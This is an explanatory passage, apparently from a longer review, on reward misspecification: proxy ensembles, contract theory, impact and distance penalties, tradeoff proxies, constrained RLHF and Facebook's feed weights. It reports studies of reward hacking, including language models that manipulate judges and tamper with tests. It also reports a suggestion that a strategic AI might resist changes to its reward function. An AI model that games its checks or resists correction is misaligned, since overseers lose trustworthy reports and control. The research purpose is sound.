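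Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain this mathematically. Suppose the reward models have bounded scores and are drawn independently from the same distribution, and developers train a language model on the average of n of them. As n grows, the result approaches what training on the distribution's mean score would achieve, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore almost eliminates the problem if the mean score is correct, but if the mean is biased, the language model ends up optimised for the bias. In the recommender system, an average of scores that all omit D would also omit D, however many scores it included.

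Their analysis also shows why a shared error that is minor under light optimisation can become severe under heavy optimisation. If the proxy overrates a response by N, and the penalty for departing from the original model has strength λ, then with optimal training the error multiplies the response's probability relative to correctly rated responses by exp(N/λ). For an error of 1, the factor is about 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. An exchange rule that stops whenever the estimates are too close to distinguish avoids this amplification, but only for errors that its designers know how to bound.

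Neth therefore seems right that a set of proxies can reduce the problem without solving it. More reward models help with random mistakes, and more varied ones help with some systematic mistakes, but a missing feature requires a new source of information.

### Filling gaps as they appear

Economists and lawyers have long dealt with contracts that leave out things that matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything the parties care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are also routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan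 for gaps instead of treating them as accidents.

Sometimes the parties to a contract leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate or let a third party, such as a court, supply the missing terms. Iterated RLHF and the exchange rule are like planned renegotiation because both revise the objective as circumstances change. By the same parallel, designers can choose whether to release a system now and correct its objective later or delay the release while they learn what the objective should include.

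Contract theory also distinguishes between what the parties can observe and what a court can verify, which helps answer Neth. An employer may see that a worker is careless with customers but be unable to prove it, so the contract can't tie pay to carelessness. Many omitted features may be like this. Moderators may notice that a community has become more hostile even though no available metric captures the change. They couldn't put hostility into a fixed proxy, but they could consider it when judging whether a small trade was worthwhile. The exchange rule is most useful for such features, and it doesn't help with features that nobody perceives.

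Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest looking at wider consequences for features that nobody perceives directly. They discuss a Google system for tagging photographs that labelled Black people as gorillas. Such offence is hard to anticipate when designing a score for tagging accuracy, but it probably affected users, advertisers, employees and publicity. A system whose reward included some of these outcomes would have had an incentive to avoid the mistake. But these outcomes are only proxies for the harm, and may change slowly or for unrelated reasons.

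People also fill gaps in a contract without renegotiating it. If a contract pays a worker to move boxes and a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. The worker can usually predict the implied terms that law and custom add to the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn. Fixed rules won't work, because the right action depends on the setting. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but not if the patients consider the vase sacred.

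An AI system that can predict such judgements could supply some omitted features before anyone revises its proxy. But it would learn from what communities notice and condemn, so it would still miss harms that nobody has recognised.

Renegotiation is also difficult because the original contract affects how willing each party is to accept a new one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a sufficiently strategic AI system might resist changes to its reward function, and that designers might have to compensate it, in terms of its original reward, for accepting them. They suggest that making the system uncertain about its reward may help by giving it a reason to value human corrections.

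## Keeping omitted features unchanged and behaviour close to what is known

Features that nobody has recognised are also hard to hold fixed, as the exchange rule requires for every feature outside the chosen pair. Designers could monitor content diversity and stop the optimiser from changing it, but they can't do this for a feature missing from their list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the features to protect are presumably numerous and unknown, and they expect general limits on an AI system's impact to be hard to implement robustly.

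Even a complete list of features would not be enough. In the recommender model, the optimiser can lower community well-being while leaving diversity unchanged, but on a real platform one change to the ranking could affect both. Features also change for outside reasons. If bad news made users miserable, an optimiser that had to keep well-being at 8 would need to counteract the effect of the news.

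Researchers have developed two alternatives to listing the omitted features. An impact penalty discourages changes to the world in general, while a distance penalty discourages departures from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that people already trust.

### Designing an impact penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build an impact penalty from a baseline state, s′, and a measure, d, of how far the world deviates from it. At each step, an AI agent with task reward r receives

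r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the agent's action and β is the strength of the penalty. Ideally, β is large enough that an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, but small enough that an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. In their example, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can avoid a penalty by removing the dish before the customer eats it.

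Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This baseline removes the incentive to interfere but creates an incentive to offset. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

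Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, later baselines contain an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, they also project both results forward, assuming the agent does nothing more.

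The deviation measure can go wrong too. If it only records whether the agent can return to the baseline, breaking one vase and breaking a hundred incur the same penalty, because both make return impossible. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all N possible states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. For other states, the designers can choose whether a longer journey lowers the value.

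Suppose a room contains three vases, and ignore how long it takes to reach each state. While every vase is intact, all eight combinations of broken and intact vases are reachable. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking two raises it to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875. The penalty now grows with the damage, but each vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, the first would still add 0.5, and the other 99 together would add slightly less than that.

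In small grid worlds, Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability with the step-by-step baseline avoided both interference and offsetting, and distinguished small irreversible changes from large ones. They describe avoiding these behaviours as a bare minimum, since other bad incentives may exist.

Relative reachability protects the ability to restore a feature but not the feature itself, a limitation that matters especially for proxies. In the recommender model, every feasible state is reachable from every other, because the optimiser can always lower some features and raise others. If the penalty ignores the length of the path between states, it is 0 all the way from (2, 4, 4, 8) to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). Well-being could be restored at any time, but an optimiser that maximises revenue and engagement has no incentive to restore it.

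### The SafeLife experiment

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces access to states with the ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use the reward

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The auxiliary goals need not resemble what people want. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the right one. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

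Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the reward, so they are an omitted feature. The side-effect score measures how much the final pattern of green cells differs from the pattern that would have formed without the agent.

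Wainwright and Eckersley introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) and wrote that impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Earlier versions of AUP had used many auxiliary goals in worlds with a few dozen states. SafeLife has billions of states, and Turner and colleagues used only one auxiliary goal for it. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to maximise that number.

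The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A simpler agent, penalised for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the world changes by itself, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

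These results are encouraging but variable. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, AUP with its default settings left just over half of the side effects rather than 27.8%. The penalty is also useful only within a narrow range of strengths. At five times the default strength the agent became more cautious, and at higher strengths it stopped moving. The benefit also depended on the auxiliary goal. A goal based on a random projection of the screen cut side effects by 48% in the fourth task but had little effect in the others.

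Turner and colleagues suggest that a single goal can work because destroying patterns reduces what an agent can achieve under many different goals. If so, AUP best protects features whose loss narrows the agent's options. Community well-being may not be one of them, because a platform can show miserable users the same range of content as happy ones.

### Reward hacking relative to a trusted policy

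A distance penalty uses existing behaviour as its reference. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reward training. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. This includes subset and tradeoff proxies that track the true reward under ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

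The definition resembles Neth's strict account of proxy failure, with the base policy in place of the starting state. It also allows the proxy to be very wrong about behaviour that the base policy never produces. In one simulation, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward depends on total commuting time, and the proxy includes average speed. In normal traffic, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes. When optimised for the proxy, the autonomous cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast while the cars behind them on the ramp waited indefinitely.

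Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true reward of any new policy. Let G be its gain in true reward over the base policy and P its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the new and base policies distribute their visits across states and actions. It is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's for each state-action pair, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. For example, if the new policy drops half of the base policy's visits and makes the rest twice as often, the divergence is 1.

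The proof has four steps:

1. Express both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and define the error as the proxy reward minus r times the true reward.
2. Under the base policy, this error has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in the pattern of visits can raise the average error to at most √((1 − r²) × χ²).
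4. The average error under the new policy is P − rG, so rearranging gives the bound.

For example, if r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.5 with a divergence of 0.36 must then raise the true reward by at least 0.175. If the same proxy gain required a divergence of 1, the bound would be −0.125, and the policy might lower the true reward.

P can never exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if P is more than √(1 − r²) times that maximum. The threshold is 60% when r is 0.8 and about 95% when r is 0.3. With a weak proxy, a policy therefore has a guarantee only if almost all its distance comes from changes that raise the proxy.

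Sometimes no policy meets the threshold. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. Optimising the bound can then do no better than keeping the base policy, for which the bound is 0. The method can therefore rule out reward hacking without guaranteeing any improvement.

### Why the penalty uses states and chi-squared divergence

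Developers of language models already use a KL divergence penalty in RLHF, which compares the output distributions of the model being trained and a reference model. Laidlaw and colleagues change both what the penalty compares and how it measures the difference.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare the states that the policies reach, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They prove that for almost any penalty on the difference in actions, there is a problem in which the penalised objective rises while the true reward falls.

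When a language model writes a single reply, the reply is one action and nothing follows it, so the two comparisons are equivalent. They differ when the model works through many steps, holds a long conversation or uses tools.

Chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that was rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the new policy makes a behaviour 100 times as frequent, that behaviour contributes about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) to KL divergence and 99 to chi-squared divergence, before each is weighted by how often the new policy does it. At 10,000 times as frequent, the unweighted contributions are about 9.2 and 9,999.

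Monteiro Paes and colleagues' analysis implies that, under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with the reward model's error. Under a chi-squared penalty, the optimal ratio of new to old probability grows only linearly with the score, so a badly overrated response gains much less.

A policy's pattern of visits has no convenient formula, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and they estimate the frequency ratio from its output. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

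### Results in five environments

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher values being better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
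| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty performed worse than the base policy every time. Penalising actions prevented most of this damage but produced essentially no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions improved on the base policy in all five environments, although a KL divergence penalty on states did better in the pandemic simulation, at −10.24.

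Two features of the experiment make the method look better than it is. For each penalty, the table uses the strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers couldn't identify if they had only the proxy. The language model test also used a larger reward model as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train directly on that model because they found that enough optimisation could game it too.

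### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. They look for the policy that does best if the true reward is the least favourable of these. The worst case has an exact formula:

G ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The term χ² − P² measures the part of the change in behaviour that doesn't raise the proxy. The correlation doesn't determine whether that part is good or bad, so in the worst case all of it is harmful.

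In the earlier example, where r is 0.8, P is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.36, the newer formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.175 to about 0.20. But both bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, when P exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). The newer formula measures the worst case more accurately and may favour a different policy, but it doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy that the older one doesn't.

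Liu and colleagues compared this "max-min" method with ORPO in the same five environments. They also trained the discriminator more thoroughly, because they found that ORPO's policies still visited states the reference policy never reached, where the correlation provides no protection. True reward for glucose is again in thousands. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy and exclude states it never visited.

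| Environment | Reference policy, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose control | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

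The max-min policies had better worst cases than ORPO in all five environments, but they earned more true reward in only two. Some of the benefit came from extra training of the discriminator. With the same extra training, ORPO's worst case for tomato watering improved to −1.09, better than the max-min policy's. In the pandemic simulation, the original ORPO earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

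A policy that copied the reference would have a worst-case score of 0. Every max-min policy in the table scored lower than that, even though its training was meant to maximise this score. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them beats the reference policy, although all five did under the actual true reward.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown, non-negative weights. This rules out many implausible rewards. When Liu and colleagues considered only the features in the proxy, the method's worst case was above the reference policy by 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulation. When they used the true reward's features, some of which were absent from training, the worst case was below the reference policy by 0.12 and 0.17, so the guarantee no longer held.

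Both methods also need a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best worst case, a choice that doesn't require knowing the true reward. In traffic, the max-min policy beat the reference policy only when r was 0.3 or 0.4, and in glucose control only when it was 0.7 or higher. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of states and actions with known true rewards. That requires some of the measurement the proxy was supposed to replace, though perhaps much less of it.

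### How much closeness can achieve

Staying close to a trusted policy mostly preserves that policy's quality. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is nearly optimal, any policy with a non-negative bound is at least as close to optimal. But if the base policy is poor, a new policy can meet the same bound and still be poor.

In the recommender system, the right distance depends on the starting point. Suppose the designers maximise revenue plus engagement quality, A + B, but limit how far the four features can move from their starting values. Here, straight-line distance between states stands in for distance between policies.

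| Starting state (A, B, C, D) | True utility at the start | With a limit of 3.8 | Best limit | True utility at the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 18.56 | 0 | 20 |
| (2, 4, 4, 8) | 18 | 19.38 | 3.8 | 19.38 |
| (0, 0, 0, 10) | 10 | 14.55 | 9.2 | 17.32 |

A limit of 3.8 is ideal from the second state, but it does harm from the first, and from the third it achieves less than two thirds of the gain possible with a looser limit. The designers can't tell from the proxy which of these states they are in. Even the best limit doesn't reach the maximum of 20 from the second or third state, because a limit controls how far the features move but not which ones lose resources.

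Laidlaw and colleagues' results differ similarly between environments. The improvement from training on the true reward is a rough estimate of what was possible. Their chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved about 84% of that improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The proxy there omits the political consequences of decisions, so distance from the base policy may not be the only obstacle. Still, a safe amount of optimisation evidently could not find the better policy. The theorem excludes states the base policy never visits, so it gives no guarantee for an improvement that requires them.

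How well a distance penalty works also depends on what the designers record. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a function of the states and actions being compared. If a platform logs only clicks and viewing time, a new ranking could reproduce the usual pattern of both while the community's well-being declined. The data must contain some trace of well-being, even if the designers don't name it as a feature.

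They could try to go further by adopting each improved policy as the next base policy. But they measured the correlation under the old policy, and the proxy may track the true reward less well under the new one, so each round would need a fresh sample of true rewards.

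## Proxies that count every feature but weigh them wrongly

If designers could list and measure every feature that matters and include them all in their proxy, the theorem about omitted features falling to their minimum would no longer apply. But they would still have to decide how much each feature counts, and getting those weights wrong produces a tradeoff proxy.

### A restaurant with the wrong priorities

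Cross and colleagues study such proxies in a variant of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In this variant, the proxy and true utility can differ only in how much of one feature makes up for a loss of another.

In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective depends on the number of meals served, m, and customer satisfaction, q, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals.

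Cross and colleagues give no figures, so suppose the budget allows any combination with m² + q² ≤ 10,000, neither feature can fall below 0, and true utility is 3m + 4q. The restaurant starts with 50 meals (m) and a satisfaction of 70 (q), so its true utility is 430.

| What the agent maximises | Final state (m, q) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3m + 4q, which is true utility | (60, 80) | 500 |
| 4m + 3q | (80, 60) | 480 |
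| 24m + 7q | (96, 28) | 400 |
| m + q³/20,000 | (100, 0) | 300 |

Swapping the two weights lowers final true utility by only 20 points, and the restaurant still ends up better than it started. The third proxy fails in Neth's strict sense, because true utility ends below 430.

The last proxy does the most damage. It too rises whenever satisfaction rises, but only very slightly when satisfaction is low. Raising satisfaction from 0 to 20 adds 0.4 to the proxy but means about two fewer meals, so the agent leaves satisfaction at 0. It would have done the same if the proxy had left out satisfaction altogether.

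### Theorem 6.1

All four final states are on the Pareto frontier, where no feature can rise unless another falls. Here the frontier is the curve from (0, 100) to (100, 0).

Theorem 6.1 applies when the set of feasible states is bounded. Let η be any level of true utility below the highest feasible level. Some tradeoff proxy is certain to bring expected true utility to η or below, as optimisation pressure grows without limit, if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. The worst state on the restaurant's frontier, (100, 0), has a true utility of 300, so a tradeoff proxy can bring true utility down to that level but no lower.

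One direction of the proof uses the fact that a tradeoff proxy can peak only on the frontier. For any feasible state off the frontier, another feasible state has more of one feature and no less of the others, and therefore a higher proxy value. If optimising the proxy always brings true utility to η or below, the frontier state where the proxy peaks must have true utility no higher than η.

For the other direction, Cross and colleagues start with a bad frontier state, s*, and construct a proxy that peaks there. No other feasible state has at least as much of every feature as s*, so they can draw a surface through s* that touches no other feasible state. Between any two points on this surface, gaining more of one feature means losing some of another. The proxy is an increasing function that is constant on this surface and lower at every other feasible state.

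In the recommender system, the worst frontier states devote all attention to one feature, as in (10, 0, 0, 0), where true utility is 10. A tradeoff proxy can therefore do more harm than the subset proxy A + B, which led to a true utility of 14.14. Low lower bounds are also dangerous with tradeoff proxies. In the happiness and beauty example, if beauty can fall to −10, some tradeoff proxy leads to a true utility of about −5.68, the same as maximising happiness alone.

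A tradeoff proxy can rarely produce the worst feasible state. One state dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Cross and colleagues show that producing the worst state requires a state that neither dominates any other state nor is dominated by one. They consider this possible but not very natural. The restaurant has no such state, because its worst outcome is serving no meals and satisfying nobody, and every other outcome improves on that.

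### How likely is a bad tradeoff proxy?

The theorem shows only that harmful tradeoff proxies exist. Estimating how likely they are requires a probability distribution over proxies, which Cross and colleagues do not specify. The last proxy in the table is contrived, and ordinary errors in the weights can be much less harmful.

Suppose the recommender's designers give revenue w times the weight of each other feature. Optimising the proxy wA + B + C + D then gives a true utility of 10(w + 3)/√(w² + 3), which is 18.90 when w is 2 and 17.32 when w is 3. If true utility starts at 18, overweighting revenue makes the proxy fail only when w exceeds about 2.55.

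This tolerance comes from the cost function, in which each extra point of revenue uses up more of the restaurant's limit than the last. If the limit were m + q ≤ 100 instead, each extra meal would reduce satisfaction by the same amount. Any proxy wm + q with w even slightly above 1 would then lead to (100, 0), worth 300, even though (0, 100) is worth 400.

The paper's other two frameworks do not use features and instead measure how often the proxy disagrees with true utility. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, designers can rule out total catastrophe only by allowing no disagreement. For example, a railway junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, and one wrong value is enough if it makes a train crash look ideal. In the continuous framework, a catastrophic proxy exists however small and rare the permitted disagreements are. The proof adds a thin spike to the proxy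 at the worst state, a construction that Cross and colleagues call unnatural.

### Nine flawed rewards

Experiments give some idea of what happens with less contrived proxies. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They distinguished three kinds of flaw:

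- Misweighting gives the right features the wrong importance, as a tradeoff proxy does.
- An ontological error uses a different feature to represent the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- A scope error measures a feature over too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

| Kind of flaw | Rewards tested | Rewards for which true reward dropped |
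|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |

The main test increased the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The only harmful misweighting in the table penalised lane changes too lightly. In Riverraid, a reward that undervalued smooth movement did no harm in this test, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell. Misweighting therefore did harm in two of the four cases. Nine rewards are a small sample and the errors had no common scale, so these results don't show that misweighting is the safest kind of error.

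In four of the five harmful cases, true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. When Pan and colleagues rewarded average speed on a motorway with an on-ramp, smaller agents learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Only larger agents blocked the ramp, as the cars did in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller agents would not have predicted the drop.

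Finer control had a similar effect in traffic, where proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell. But more capability sometimes helped. In another version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points.

Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on what the patient wants. Larger agents lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they assumed the patient wants the lowest expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 per unit and emergency visits at $1,350 each. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger agent.

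A strong correlation between the two rewards did not protect against harm. The correlation was positive in all but one environment, even in most cases where optimisation did harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives a theoretical counterpart to this result by splitting a reward into a true component and a spurious one. In its two-response example, training lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward appeared to predict acceptability before training.

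### Adding up rewards for language models

Developers of language models often combine several rewards into a weighted sum, so they have to decide how much each reward counts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training an agent that uses tools. Its developers rewarded correct answers and added points for grounding, low cost, valid actions and avoiding redundant steps. This sum improved behaviour more than rewarding correctness alone. But the agent earned the extra points whether or not its answer was right, and they were often easier to earn than the points for a correct answer, so it could neglect correctness.

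The effect of a weight therefore depends on how hard the feature is to raise. Even if correctness has the largest weight, optimisation may favour other features if an hour of training on them adds more points to the score.

A sum also lets good scores hide a very bad one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have the same total as four scores of 0.7. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) sets a threshold for each reward and gives less credit for gains above it, so that training concentrates on whatever is still inadequate.

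*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) goes further by using the minimum of three pass-or-fail scores, for format, length and diversity. A response that fails one test scores zero, even if it passes the other two.

Maximising the minimum of graded scores requires no explicit weights, but the choice of units still weights the features, and can do so wrongly. In the restaurant, maximising the smaller of m and q leads to about 71 of each, for a true utility of 495. If the designers recorded satisfaction out of 10 instead of 100, the same rule would lead to about 10 meals and near-perfect satisfaction. True utility would then be about 428, slightly below its starting value.

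Language models have also found more ways to exploit a score than Pan and colleagues' agents did. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a progression from inflating surface features, such as length, to inventing plausible reasoning, manipulating the judge and finally tampering with the tests. Better weights would help with only some of these, because if an agent can rewrite a test, a higher weight on passing it rewards the tampering more.

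### Constrained RLHF

Another approach is to let the weights change during training, as Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) do in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They observe that overoptimisation sets in at a different level for each reward, and call this level the reward's proxy point.

They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the replies with an average of several other automatic measures of vocabulary and diversity instead of human judges. This average rose and then fell when they maximised either reward alone.

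The two proxy points also depended on each other. When Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the evaluation scores across combinations of the two rewards, its peak was not at the pair of points they had found separately. Using the joint peak as the target gave better results.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its original version while holding each reward at its proxy point. It works with the objective

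−KL + Σ ξᵢ × (vᵢ − θᵢ)

where KL is the model's KL divergence from its original version, vᵢ is the average value of reward i, θᵢ is its proxy point and ξᵢ is its weight. Training alternates between two adjustments:

1. Change the model to raise the objective, using the current weights.
2. Raise the weight of any reward that is below its proxy point, and lower the weight of any reward that is above it.

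A weight can become negative, and training then pushes that reward back down. A variant treats the proxy points as minimums, so its weights never go below zero. Both versions beat training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, as many as they used to find the proxy points. The variant let the intent reward rise above its proxy point, which may explain why it did slightly worse than the original.

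The main method also held up better than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long. However, setting the targets 10% too low made performance level off early, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimisation.

These results come from one small model with two rewards and no human judges, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how it scales. The method also needs some access to the true measure to locate the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation required with a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, though they note that the range of workable targets was small, which made good ones easier to find.

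Later work has adapted the approach. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses it as a baseline with one learned reward model, and locates the proxy point by comparison with a gold model. With only one reward, the method no longer balances different aims and mainly determines how far to raise that reward. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses a weakness in the theory, which guaranteed convergence only for the average of the models produced during training, not for the last one. It maximises one aim while setting minimum levels for others, which protects them from neglect but doesn't stop a reward from rising past the point where it is useful.

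Like the exchange rule, constrained RLHF changes the proxy as the state changes. But it adjusts its weights according to each reward's distance from a target, while the exchange rule compares what a little more of each feature is worth. Suppose the recommender's designers set a target of 5 for every feature. Adjustable weights could hold the system at its best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), but the designers would need to know that state in advance. If the resource limit then rose from 100 to 400, the best state would be (10, 10, 10, 10). Fixed targets would keep true utility at 20 instead of 40, while the exchange rule would keep raising it as long as someone could compare the features.

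The weights contain part of the information that the exchange rule needs. If training finds the best solution, a reward's weight equals the extra KL divergence required to raise its target slightly. Moskovitz and colleagues treat KL divergence as a resource that the model uses up. Calculating sensitivity also requires the marginal gain in true utility, which only the evaluation score can provide.

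### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

Facebook set such weights by hand for a news feed used by billions of people. In 2017, the company wanted to reverse a decline in how much people posted and talked to each other. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, used internal documents to trace how its ranking system began to count an emoji reaction as five likes. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like" and suggested a stronger response. The extra weight applied to "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" as well as "angry", and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the article's headline for obscuring this.

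In January 2018, Facebook reorganised the feed around "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a way to improve users' well-being, and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal documents that the company was also worried about falling engagement. They report the points it used to measure success:

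| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to KEYT, the company had informed these values by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

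By the company's own measures, the change partly worked. Time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined, and internal researchers concluded that the harm from emphasising reshares and comments outweighed the benefits.

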